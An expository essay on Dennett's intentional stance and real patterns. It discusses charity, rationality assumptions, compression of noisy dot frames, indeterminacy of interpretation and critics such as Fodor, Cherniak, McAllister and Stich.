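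Bennett uses the same method to decide what an animal believes or wants. A monkey that gives a warning call may want its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb trees. If it also calls when they could use the information for something other than climbing, the wish to inform them explains all the calls, while the wish to make them climb explains only some. By this standard the thermostat has no beliefs, whereas Dennett and McCarthy say it has a few.

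In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a few rational acts support predictions of more only because we take them as signs of a system designed to be rational, either by natural selection or by something that natural selection produced. She compares this with seeing a corner of a sheet of paper on which the ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Millikan makes good design part of what an intentional system is, whereas Dennett treats it only as grounds for expecting the intentional stance to work.

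### What a believer must infer

The interpreter also has to assume that a system combines its beliefs to draw conclusions. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We expect it to go right, because we suppose it believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left. We can't predict where the mouse will go from these two beliefs unless we also assume it concludes that it had better not go left.

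Dennett generalises the point in a short argument:

1. An interpreter ascribes certain beliefs to a system in order to predict what it will do.
2. Unless she supposes that it also believes what follows from them, she cannot rule out its doing something utterly stupid.
3. If she cannot rule that out, she has gained no predictive power.
4. She must therefore suppose that the system believes what follows from its beliefs.

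For Dennett, an interpreter can say either that a mouse believes a logical truth or that it follows a rule of inference, and her predictions will be the same. He does not picture the mouse reflecting on logic. But the interpreter cannot replace every rule with a belief, because the mouse would then need another belief about how to use each belief, and so on without end. Dennett takes this point from Lewis Carroll.

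The argument gives a good reason to think that a believer draws some conclusions, but "what follows" in the last step seems to mean all of them. No creature could draw every conclusion that follows from even one belief. The belief that it is raining implies that it is raining and it is raining, and so on through ever longer sentences, most of which nobody could read in a lifetime.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Christopher Cherniak argues that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its own beliefs and desires. He describes someone who lives below a dam, does not want to drown, and believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If this person drew no inferences, he would never conclude that the dam will break, and his beliefs would give him no reason to flee. But if belief required every inference, people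 would have no beliefs.

Cherniak also rejects the weaker demand that a believer make every useful inference. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people at the time badly wanted to know whether it followed from the accepted axioms of number theory, and none of them could tell. Nobody concluded that these people didn't believe the axioms.

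In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that knowing a creature's beliefs can help predict what it will do even if it reasons imperfectly. They imagine creatures who believe p, and also believe that if p then q, but go on to believe q only 87 per cent of the time. An interpreter would still learn a lot from knowing what these creatures believed. She could even predict some of their failures, just as a chess player whose opponent regularly falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, can count on him to overlook the next one.

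Dennett objects to lowering the standard because he thinks any particular level of permitted error would be arbitrary. He compares it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than k illegal moves counts as legal. If weak players made three unnoticed illegal moves in an average game, we would say that they were playing chess and making mistakes, not that they were playing a different game in which k is three. Similarly, someone who refuses to accept a consequence of what he has said can't defend himself by pointing out that believers are allowed a few lapses.

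Cherniak replies that psychology can set the level for a particular kind of creature. People find some inferences much easier than others, and they do better when they have all the premises in mind. Suppose a man is thinking that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and also that he is playing it. It would be very odd if he failed to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he has not thought about the landlord for months, failing to draw that conclusion would be quite ordinary.

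The chess comparison explains why a lapse is still a mistake, but it does not show that an interpreter must predict as if lapses never happened. Dennett's interpreter already lowers her estimate of a system's rationality as she goes, and in 1981 Dennett added that she needs only the implications relevant to the system's present situation. For prediction, this is close to Cherniak's view, and the argument about the mouse supports nothing stronger.

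### Interpreting a stranger

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) reached a similar view of belief by thinking about language. He asked how someone could understand a stranger without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the stranger thinks. He called this task radical interpretation.

In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe another circular problem for Davidson's interpreter. To know what the stranger's sentence means, she needs to know what he believes when he says it, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to hold one fixed while studying the other.

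Suppose the man under the tree speaks an unknown language and says the same few words whenever it starts to rain. The observer may be able to tell that he thinks the sentence is true before she knows what it means. If she assumes that he is usually right about the weather, she can guess that it means "it is raining". If she allowed that he might be wrong every time, the words could mean almost anything. She then tests the guess against his other sentences and revises it if they make no sense together.

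Davidson called the assumption that makes this possible the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes two parts of it. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs fit together logically (coherence) and that they are mostly true of his surroundings (correspondence). She has to judge both by her own standards, since she has no others.

Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that Davidson saw charity as a requirement, not as generosity. He held that anyone who ascribes beliefs and desires is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. On his view this is part of what it is to have beliefs, because a belief is about something only if the believer has many true beliefs about the same thing. If a man thought that rain was dry, rose out of the ground and had nothing to do with clouds, we would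 start to doubt that he was thinking about rain.

Davidson applied this idea more narrowly than Dennett, since he denied that creatures without language have beliefs. He may also have required too much coherence. He doubted that anything could convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak answers that people's preferences often are inconsistent, and that Davidson has slipped from requiring a large degree of consistency to requiring perfect consistency.

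Fodor and Lepore question whether believers have to be rational at all. Dennett argued that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it mostly produced true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that, if so, the truth of most of our beliefs is an empirical discovery, and philosophers could refute scepticism by consulting the fossil record. They add that natural selection doesn't favour every feature of the animals it favours. Sheep are stupid and have survived, but it doesn't follow that nature selected them for stupidity.

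Perhaps beliefs are mostly true by definition. Fodor and Lepore respond by inventing "shmeliefs", which are just like beliefs except that their definition doesn't require most of them to be true, and suggest that people may have shmeliefs instead. To answer this, they say, Dennett would have to show that no state could be about anything unless it met the requirements of charity. Davidson tries to show this with his argument about rain, but the argument works only if what a state is about depends on the believer's other beliefs, which Fodor denies.

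### Charity and humanity

An interpreter can also go wrong by assuming that too many of a stranger's beliefs are true. Suppose the stranger is under the tree on a clear evening, and a sprinkler he can't see is drumming on the leaves. He says what he usually says when it rains and pulls up his hood. An interpreter who wanted to count as many of his beliefs as possible as true might decide that the words mean only "water is falling". It is more natural to conclude that he wrongly thinks it is raining, because most people in his position would think so too.

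The American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter assumes that a stranger's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as her own. She ascribes to him what she would have thought and wanted in his place, including mistakes, so he has to be intelligible to her but not ideally rational.

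Dennett's own rule, that people believe what they ought to believe, would lead to the same conclusion about the sprinkler, because he allows for false beliefs that have an explanation. The two approaches lead to different conclusions when someone reasons badly. An interpreter who often misses knight forks can expect a player like herself to miss them too, whereas asking what that player ought to notice would mislead her. But imagining herself in the other's place helps her much less with a chess computer that plays better than she does, or with Dennett's creatures on a distant planet.

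Fodor and Lepore raise another objection to defining belief this way. A three-year-old hears his father talking about the difference between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, those that hold by definition and those that depend on the world). The child may rightly think that his father has beliefs about this that a three-year-old can't understand. He could not think so if ascribing a belief meant comparing it with something he might say himself. This is a good objection to the principle of humanity as a theory of what belief is, but the principle can still be a sensible way of guessing what other people think.

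### Anscombe's order in action

The observer explains why the man is under the tree by setting out a piece of reasoning. It is raining, the tree will keep the rain off, he wants to stay dry, and so he stands there. The man may not have thought through any of this. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), made the same point about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning. She thought the account would usually be absurd as a description of what goes on in people's minds, but that it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

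Asking "Why?" reveals this order. Anscombe holds that an act is intentional if the question applies to it in a certain sense, one that calls for a reason for acting. If someone says that she knocked a cup off the table because she was startled, she has explained what happened but has not given a reason for acting. Anscombe's best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people inside. Someone who saw only his arm could not tell that he was working a pump, filling a tank or poisoning anyone.

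This helps explain how Dennett's method can work without any knowledge of a person's inner processes. The interpreter reasons to find where an act fits in a larger pattern, but the person may have acted out of habit. The method leaves open what inside the person produces the pattern.

### Beliefs as inner causes

As Dennett (1988) describes Fodor's position in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, beliefs and desires are real states that have definite contents and cause things to happen. On this view, seeing the rain produces a particular state in the man, which combines with his desire to stay dry and sends him under the tree. Dennett compares having a belief, on this kind of view, to having a virus. An observer may guess correctly from the symptoms, but whether the guess is right depends on what is inside the patient.

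Fodor's view that reasons are causes fits the way we ordinarily explain what people do. Davidson shared this view, although he rejected Fodor's account of what gives beliefs their content. Suppose the man wants both to stay dry and to avoid his neighbour, and going under the tree would achieve both. He may still have gone there only because of the rain, and we would naturally say that the desire to stay dry moved him. A defender of Dennett can say that the difference between acting on one desire and acting on the other lies in what the man would have done in other circumstances, for instance whether he would have stayed after the rain stopped. Fodor could answer that something in the man must make this true.

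Fodor also thought that a state could be about something because of its causal link to that thing, whatever else the person believed. He accepted the consequence that someone's whole mental life might consist of the thought that three is a prime number. Dennett finds the idea more doubtful in the case of a young child who uses the word "father" and recognises his own, but shows no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". For Fodor, there is a definite fact about whether the child has the concept of a father, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett prefers to say that the child gradually gets closer to having the adult concept as he learns. Dennett's account seems to be the better description of how children learn, but it doesn't prove that Fodor is wrong about what fixes content.

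If beliefs are inner causes, there may be laws about them that have nothing to do with rationality. Fodor and Lepore point out that everyone can predict that the Moon will look larger near the horizon without knowing whether any reasoning lies behind the illusion. They also expect tomorrow's newspaper to arrive, though they have never asked about the newsboy's motives, because he intends to bring it and people generally do what they intend.

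These examples show that an interpreter doesn't have to assume rationality afresh for every prediction. But she must already know what the newsboy intends. The chess player's weakness also makes sense only against a background of more rational behaviour. Losing a piece to a fork is a mistake only if he wants to keep his pieces and knows how they move. Fodor and Lepore say that anyone who claims such a background is needed must argue for it, and the example of the man under the tree provides at least part of that argument.

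Dennett's main reply to Fodor repeats his point about sentence-like structures in the brain. He argues that successful predictions establish a pattern in behaviour, and that a matching pattern inside the head is a further hypothesis. He still recommends pursuing that hypothesis. For comparison, biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as separate units, each with its own stretch of DNA, even though the molecular details didn't fit this picture perfectly.

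For some years Dennett called his view of beliefs instrumentalism, which usually means the idea that a theory is only a tool for prediction. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regard the name as a tactical error and said he had always been a sort of realist about beliefs.

Even if Fodor is right, the observer in the park can't infer the man's belief from a single act, since the same inner state would have different effects in someone who wanted to get wet. A brain scan might not settle the question either. In 1971 Dennett imagined a neurological theory that could predict every sentence a person would agree to. We would still have to decide whether the theory had identified the person's beliefs or only "a set of assent-inducers", and Dennett thought this would depend on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were.

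## How much disorder a pattern can bear

Nobody's behaviour fits a rational pattern perfectly. People forget to stop for wine and mistake sprinklers for rain, so an interpreter has to treat some of their behaviour as noise, meaning departures from the pattern she relies on. But if she treated too much of it as noise, she would have no pattern left. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) works out how much noise a pattern can bear by starting with a set of printed dots, which is much simpler than a person.

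### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six. In every row it printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes a line of five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random, more often in some frames than in others. In frame D the squares are almost perfect, while in frame F nobody can see them.

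Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She could state the colour of each dot in turn, which takes one bit (a single yes-or-no answer) per dot, or 900 bits in total. This list, called a bit map, works for any picture, however disorderly. For frame D, she could send a shorter message that describes the bar code and says which few dots break it.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the full list will reproduce it. Dennett builds on this definition, counting a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

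Dennett argues that naming the frames and sending only the letter F does not count as a shorter description, because the names would have to cover every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2<sup>900</sup> of these, so most of the names would be about as long as a bit map.

Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, reprint the essay with noise ratios of 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent for frames A to F. These agree with Dennett's own remarks, since he describes A and C as bar code with 25 per cent noise and D as nearly perfect. He doesn't calculate how many bits each frame needs, but a standard formula gives a good estimate. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong, the number of bits needed to say which ones is about

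900 × [−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)].

The part in square brackets is the entropy. It measures how many ways the wrong dots can be arranged, because the message has to specify one arrangement. For frame D, *p* is 0.01 and the entropy is about 0.081, so the exceptions take about 73 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to specify them | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
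| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The saving in description length shrinks quickly, and nearly half of it is gone when only a tenth of the dots are wrong. Predictive accuracy falls more slowly. Someone who guessed the colour of each dot by assuming bar code would be right 90 per cent of the time in frame B and 75 per cent of the time in frame A. So a pattern can still predict well when it shortens an exact description only a little.

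These figures assume an efficient code. If the sender listed the position of each wrong dot, she would need about ten bits for each, since there are 900 positions. That would work for frame D, but for frame B the list would take about 900 bits and save nothing. Dennett allows for this by saying the description must be "suitably encoded".

The table also leaves out the bits needed to describe the bar code itself. This matters in frame E, where the 77 bits saved are only enough for nine or ten letters of ordinary computer text. But Dennett treats a frame as a window on a much larger supply of data. If the same noisy bars went on for 90,000 dots, the saving would be about 7,700 bits, and the description of the bars would hardly grow. A weak pattern can therefore be worth finding if it continues for long enough. An interpreter who knows someone for years is better able to use such a pattern than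 one who watches him for five minutes.

The worst possible noise level is 50 per cent, not 100, because errors do the most damage when they are unpredictable. If 99 per cent of the dots were wrong, the frame would be an almost perfect negative of the bar code and as easy to describe as frame D. Similarly, a child who always does the opposite of what he is told is easy to predict.

A pattern can exist without people noticing it. If someone rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits (a code using sixteen symbols), hardly anyone could tell it from a random string, although it would contain the same information. Noticing a pattern also depends on knowledge. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Dennett concludes that other creatures might easily see patterns that we miss,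 and that those patterns would have been there all along.

### Simple patterns and accurate ones

An interpreter seldom wants an exact record of what someone did. Dennett points out that we can describe frame A as bar code with a full list of exceptions, as bar code with 25 per cent noise, or just as bar code. The listener in Mrs Gardner's kitchen was content with the last kind of description.

Leaving out the exceptions makes a description shorter but less accurate, so an interpreter has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, compares the options by adding the length of each model to the length of the corrections it needs, and prefers the model with the lowest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. One model repeats "01" eight times. It takes only 2 bits to state, ignoring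 the instruction to repeat, but gets ten digits wrong. Gładziejewski counts each error as one bit for simplicity, so the total is 12. A second model repeats "01101111" twice, which takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits and makes no errors. The second model has the lowest total of the three, though it is neither the simplest nor the most accurate.

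Repeating "01101110" twice is a better model than any of these, because it takes 8 bits and makes no errors. The comparison can only find the best model that someone has thought of, and there is no general way to be sure that nobody will think of a shorter one. As Gładziejewski says, the length of the shortest possible description is not computable. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) uses the same kind of total to define emergence. A new pattern emerges when a more complex model makes the overall description of the data shorter.

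The shortest description is not always the best one to use. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot in a series will be. Jones sees a bar code with a lot of noise, as in frame E. He always bets on the bar code and budgets for his losses. Brown has found some regularity in the dots that Jones dismisses as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but its predictions are wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

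Suppose Jones and Brown each make one-dollar bets at even odds. Jones wins 67 bets in a hundred and makes an average of 34 cents a bet, while Brown wins 95 and makes 90 cents. But Brown has to calculate a lot before each bet. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones will earn more.

Dennett therefore thinks that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how fast the bettor can work, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort he can spare. In animals, this choice is often a result of evolution. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who pointed out that an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground full of ants. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering, or assume that everyone in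 a market is perfectly rational and informed.

The intentional stance is more like Jones's method than Brown's, because it relies on the simple assumption of rationality and accepts some errors. An interpreter who learns that her chess opponent misses knight forks has, like Brown, found a pattern in the noise, and she can decide whether it is worth remembering.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett next applies the idea to a pattern that nobody could see just by looking. It occurs in Life, the grid world in which McCarthy imagined his robots. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented Life, and its only law is a rule about each cell's eight neighbours. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies the rule carefully can predict the state of every cell at every future step, so from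 the physical stance there is no noise.

Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five that changes shape as the rule is applied and, after four steps, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Someone who knows this can predict what a glider will do without working out each cell, but there is a small risk that stray cells will drift in and break it up. Her generalisations therefore need words like "usually".

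In principle, one could build a universal computer, which can run any program, out of such parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would have to be three kilometres across. The machine would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it.

Dennett supposes that a computer of this kind is playing chess against itself. To predict its next move from the physical stance, someone would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which means applying the rule about 10<sup>18</sup> times. From the intentional stance, she can look for White's best move instead. She also needs to know which streams of gliders stand for which moves, but once she has worked this out, she can use it for the rest of the game.

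This shortcut can fail if the system is poorly designed or breaks down, which in Life could happen because of stray debris. Dennett thinks the shortcut is just as worthwhile in ordinary life. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we can predict that he will duck. Nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

A description of frame D that includes the exceptions lets someone rebuild the whole frame. The prediction that White will take the queen leaves out nearly everything in the chess player's bit map, so nobody could rebuild its 10<sup>13</sup> cells from it, and the prediction is not a shorter version of the bit map. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the practice of data science makes it hard to regard high-level models as compressed data in Dennett's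 sense, and that this undermines the usual argument for real patterns.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, avoids this difficulty by stating the test differently. He says that whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, and especially on how well they explain and predict. For example, a physicist would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers to describe a small sealed box of fluid atom by atom. The theory of fluids leaves out the individual atoms and uses a few smoothly varying quantities, such as density and temperature, but it still predicts what the fluid will do. Wallace's version suits the intentional stance better than the strict test does, because an interpreter wants to know about moves and purchases and has no use for an exact record of cells or muscles. But it is less precise, because there is no formula for usefulness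 that would give figures like those for the frames.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett thinks that interpreters of a person can be in the same position as Jones and Brown when they bet on dots. He imagines that the two men each spend a long time working out the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree in outline but not in every detail, because each has simplified her differently, so they sometimes make different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

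Dennett denies that what Ella does will show who was right about her. Suppose Jones and Brown have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agreed on 900 of them and were right about 850. They disagreed on the other 100, and each was right 50 times. Both have then been right 900 times out of 1,000. Suppose too that nobody can find a pattern in who is right when they disagree. If Ella does kill herself, Jones will count it as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak and not the lobster. Her death would matter far more than what she ordered for dinner, but it would still count as only one prediction in judging which interpretation is better.

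Dennett concludes that two equally reliable and compact interpretations can disagree even about crucial acts, and that such a disagreement is still a case of indeterminacy. But he thinks some interpretations can be refuted. If Jones could defend his interpretation of Ella only by attributing one bizarre belief after another to her, it would simply be wrong.

Dennett grants that a close look at Ella just before the act would probably have favoured Brown. But anyone who looked at her in that much detail would have moved to the design or physical stance. Jones and Brown had both chosen to ignore such details because ignoring them made their predictions easy.

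If beliefs were definite inner states, as Fodor holds, one of these interpretations could still be correct. The bars would then be like those in Dennett's frames, which a program made by adding noise to a perfect pattern. Dennett also made bars without starting from a perfect pattern. He scattered dots more thickly around five points in each row, with no edges anywhere. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the colour of the majority, and fairly sharp bars gradually appeared. Dennett thinks the apparent precision of beliefs may have a similar origin, because people have to put complicated states of mind into separate words. His example shows that a clear pattern can arise without a clear original, but not which kind of process goes on in people.

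Davidson also accepted that two interpretations could be equally good, but he found this much less troubling. He compared them to two temperature scales. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody thinks the readings contradict each other or that temperature is unreal. Dennett considers the comparison flawed because people using Fahrenheit never predict ice when people using Celsius predict water, whereas Jones and Brown make different bets about Ella.

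People who make the same predictions about a system may still disagree about which of its acts are mistakes. In an earlier essay, Dennett described two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running. Both think it sometimes makes mistakes, but they disagree about when. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Bennett calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy unanswerable, but says he has no idea how much there actually is. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, draws a milder conclusion from the same analogy. He argues that a report of someone's belief describes it without specifying its exact content, because no description can capture all the detail. On this view, two different reports may both be fair descriptions of one belief.

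A mathematical result limits Dennett's argument. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, cites a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield about models of a data source. They proved that, among the models that predict as well as the data allow, the simplest is essentially unique. If Jones and Brown used everything they could ever learn from Ella's behaviour, they should therefore arrive at the same model. On the hundred occasions when they disagreed, that model would presumably have given even odds, which neither of them did. Dennett's indeterminacy depends on both interpreters settling for an easier model. This is a reasonable assumption, since everyone who uses the intentional stance does so, and the best possible model of Ella might not mention beliefs at all. But the indeterminacy then comes partly from the interpreters' need to simplify.

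### Are there too many patterns?

Dennett's test is meant to separate real patterns from bogus ones, but McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that it cannot. Any data set is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, so every pattern is present in every data set, with varying amounts of noise.

McAllister shows that scientists often find several patterns in the same data and take all of them seriously. Sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity varies from place to place. It is about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, winds and the density of the water. An oceanographer interested in only one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

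McAllister argues that a pattern's power to shorten a description is a poor guide to whether anything real produced it. Suppose some cause produces a pattern in an experiment. By changing the other causes, we can add enough noise to hide the pattern, or make a bogus pattern fit the results better. The original cause is still operating, but its pattern no longer passes the test. He also rejects successful prediction as a criterion. A pattern that fits new data badly is still present in the data, but with more noise, and he thinks any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

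Frame F is a good example of a hidden cause, since the program that made it printed bars before obscuring them with noise. Dennett accepts that a pattern nobody could detect even in principle is not really a pattern, whatever produced the dots. He seems to be asking which patterns an interpreter can use, whereas McAllister is asking which patterns are evidence of causes in the world. For an interpreter, the limit on noise is not arbitrary, because she gains nothing from predictions that are no better than chance.

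Dennett's test is also much harder to pass than McAllister's argument suggests. Describing frame D as a checkerboard with exceptions would be no shorter than listing every dot, because about half the dots would be exceptions. Most frames have no pattern by this test, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible frames. Fewer than one in a thousand frames can be shortened by more than ten bits.

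However, the test does count too many patterns of another kind as real. Suppose someone describes frame D as bar code but puts every bar one dot too far to the right. This misplaces one dot in ten, so the description has nearly a hundred exceptions instead of nine. Specifying them takes about 440 bits, only half the length of the bit map, so the misplaced bars count as a real pattern even though they are just a bad copy of the correct ones.

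The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude such cases in 2007. They required a real pattern to support predictions that no physically possible device could make from another real pattern with less computation. McAllister objects that this would leave only one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, agree with the aim but argue that the definition doesn't achieve it. They want to count a pattern as real only if ignoring it would leave the description of the world incomplete.

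Their own definition uses the length of the shortest program that can produce the data given some other information. The misplaced bars show how this helps. Supplying them can make a program much shorter if it has no other information about frame D, but they are redundant if the program already has the correct bars. Several patterns can still be real, provided each adds something. Real patterns can also be partial. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA in which a particular pair of chemical letters is unusually common, though nobody could reconstruct a genome from their locations. Beliefs are also partial, since knowing all of someone's beliefs would not tell us how he moves his fingers.

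Millhouse has proposed a different repair, based on how hard it is to read a pattern into a system. The Santa Fe Institute explains that the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. One example is a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon. This criterion would count against a story about a lectern's wishes that someone keeps adjusting to fit whatever happens to the lectern. The chess player in Life does much better, because a single scheme for reading the gliders works for every move.

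Ladyman adds in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is a misleading model for science because a glider shows up only in the cells. Scientists accept that something is real when different kinds of evidence point to it, as when several independent methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of a substance. Beliefs can meet this standard fairly well. If the man under the tree believes that it is raining, he might say so, step away from the drip and later advise a friend to take an umbrella.

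### Worse by degrees, and worse than what?

None of these repairs sets a noise level at which the intentional stance suddenly stops working. The 50 per cent limit for the frames applies only because each dot has two possible colours and the bar code is equally likely to be right or wrong about it. With more options, an interpreter can be wrong most of the time and still do far better than chance. If a chess player has thirty legal moves, someone who predicts the move correctly a quarter of the time is doing very well, since a random guess would be right about one time in thirty. Ruling out bad moves also helps. Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually eliminate about ninety per cent of the legal moves, and if the actual move is always among the rest, the interpreter needs about 3.3 fewer bits to specify each move.

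Nobody has calculated such a figure for a person's whole life, and it isn't clear how anyone could. The frames are already divided into dots, but there is no agreed way to divide what someone does into separate items. As with the frames, though, every unexplained exception adds to the work of using an interpretation, and so does every change in what the person wants. The interpretation is worth keeping as long as it saves more work than these additions require and no other method gives the same predictions with less work.

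The philosopher Paul Churchland agrees that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour remarkably well, but he expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so superior that people will give up the idea of beliefs, except perhaps in casual conversation. Dennett grants that a description of the brain could in principle explain much of what an interpreter dismisses as noise. A description of every neuron would explain the most, but it would be close to a bit map, and hardly anyone could use it in practice. To replace the intentional stance, neuroscientists would have to find something more accurate that is still quick enough to use while the other person is talking. Dennett thinks this is possible but offers to bet against it.

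## Mistakes, contradictions and self-deception

When someone does something unexpected, an interpreter can treat the act as an error or change her account of what he believes and wants until the act makes sense. Dennett thinks people try changing the account first and question the person's reasoning only when that fails. Stich thinks people are much quicker to say that someone has simply made a mistake.

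### How the stance gives way

In 1971, Dennett described an interpreter who first assumes that a system reasons well, then lowers her estimate one rule at a time. When a creature follows *modus ponens* (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B") on some subjects but not on others, the interpreter can replace the general rule in her account with narrower ones. For example, if a mouse draws the right conclusions about cats but never about owls, she credits it with a rule about cats.

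Each such change makes her account longer and her predictions harder to work out. She used to predict the mouse's next move from its beliefs by asking what would be sensible, but now she also has to check whether this mouse is sensible about this subject. Dennett thinks that if she makes enough of these changes, she will have dropped the assumption of rationality entirely and will be predicting the mouse from a list of the responses its design produces, which is the design stance.

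Dennett thinks we sometimes do the same with people. In his example, an asylum attendant who wants a patient to eat might tell him to leave his food alone, because the patient obsessively resists suggestions. Dennett finds this radically unlike how people normally deal with one another. But the attendant could also say that the patient wants to defy her, which is an intentional explanation, so it is not always clear when someone has given up the stance.

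Dennett recommends the design stance to psychologists even when their subjects behave sensibly. Psychologists want to explain intelligence, and they can't do that by assuming it, so he advises them to look for the underlying design.

### Contradictions and lapses

An interpreter normally expects people who can talk to have reasonable beliefs and to report them accurately. These expectations can conflict. Suppose a man says that his sister has never lied to him, and an hour later complains about a lie she told him last year. The interpreter must either assume he is reasonable and conclude that he can't mean both statements, or take him at his word and attribute contradictory beliefs to him. Dennett says that neither choice gives the interpreter a "stable resting place", and that no coherent intentional description fits the case.

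The difficulty is practical as well as logical, because if the sister makes an excuse tomorrow, an interpreter would predict from one of the man's beliefs that he will accept it and from the other that he won't. The interpreter can still predict where he will go to work and what he will order for lunch, so a contradiction undermines only the predictions that depend on it.

Dennett is more relaxed about creatures that can't talk. We still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid belief, but we grow more hesitant as the behaviour becomes less adaptable. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and people who say it "believes" this is its mother use the word with some reservation.

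Dennett also held that the intentional stance cannot, in principle, predict lapses. The interpreter predicts what a system will do by working out what it would be reasonable to do, and a lapse is never the reasonable thing to do. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett admits that people do say such things as "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." He calls these predictions loose generalisations about human frailty, and thinks that anyone who supported them rigorously would be predicting from the design or physical stance.

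### Stich's ordinary mistakes

Stich begins his objection with the example of a boy at a neighbourhood lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. By Dennett's account, Stich should first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Instead, Stich assumes the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

Stich also imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a mistake calculating the setting by hand. Or perhaps he knew about a nearby asteroid but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but Stich argues that neither makes sense if having beliefs means being perfectly rational, because a perfectly rational agent makes no such mistakes and forgets nothing relevant.

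Desires raise a similar problem, because an interpreter who ascribed only the desires people ought to have could not explain some of what they do. A man who is allergic to chocolate knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and eats it anyway. His desire is irrational. Another man dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert because he wants a particular spider for his collection. That desire is harmless, but it would be odd to say that he ought to have it.

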